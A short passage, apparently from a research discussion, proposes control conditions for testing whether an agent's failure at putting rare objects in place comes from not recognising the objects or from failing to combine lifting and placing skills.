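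A uniform control for the putting task could take two forms. The agent could practise putting all fifty objects, but then the test would no longer require it to combine skills. Or it could practise lifting all fifty equally often while still putting only the original ten, which would show how much of the problem comes from not recognising rare objects. Testing the existing agent on lifting the rare objects would also help. If it could lift them reliably but not put them in the right place, more experience of the objects alone would be unlikely to close the gap.
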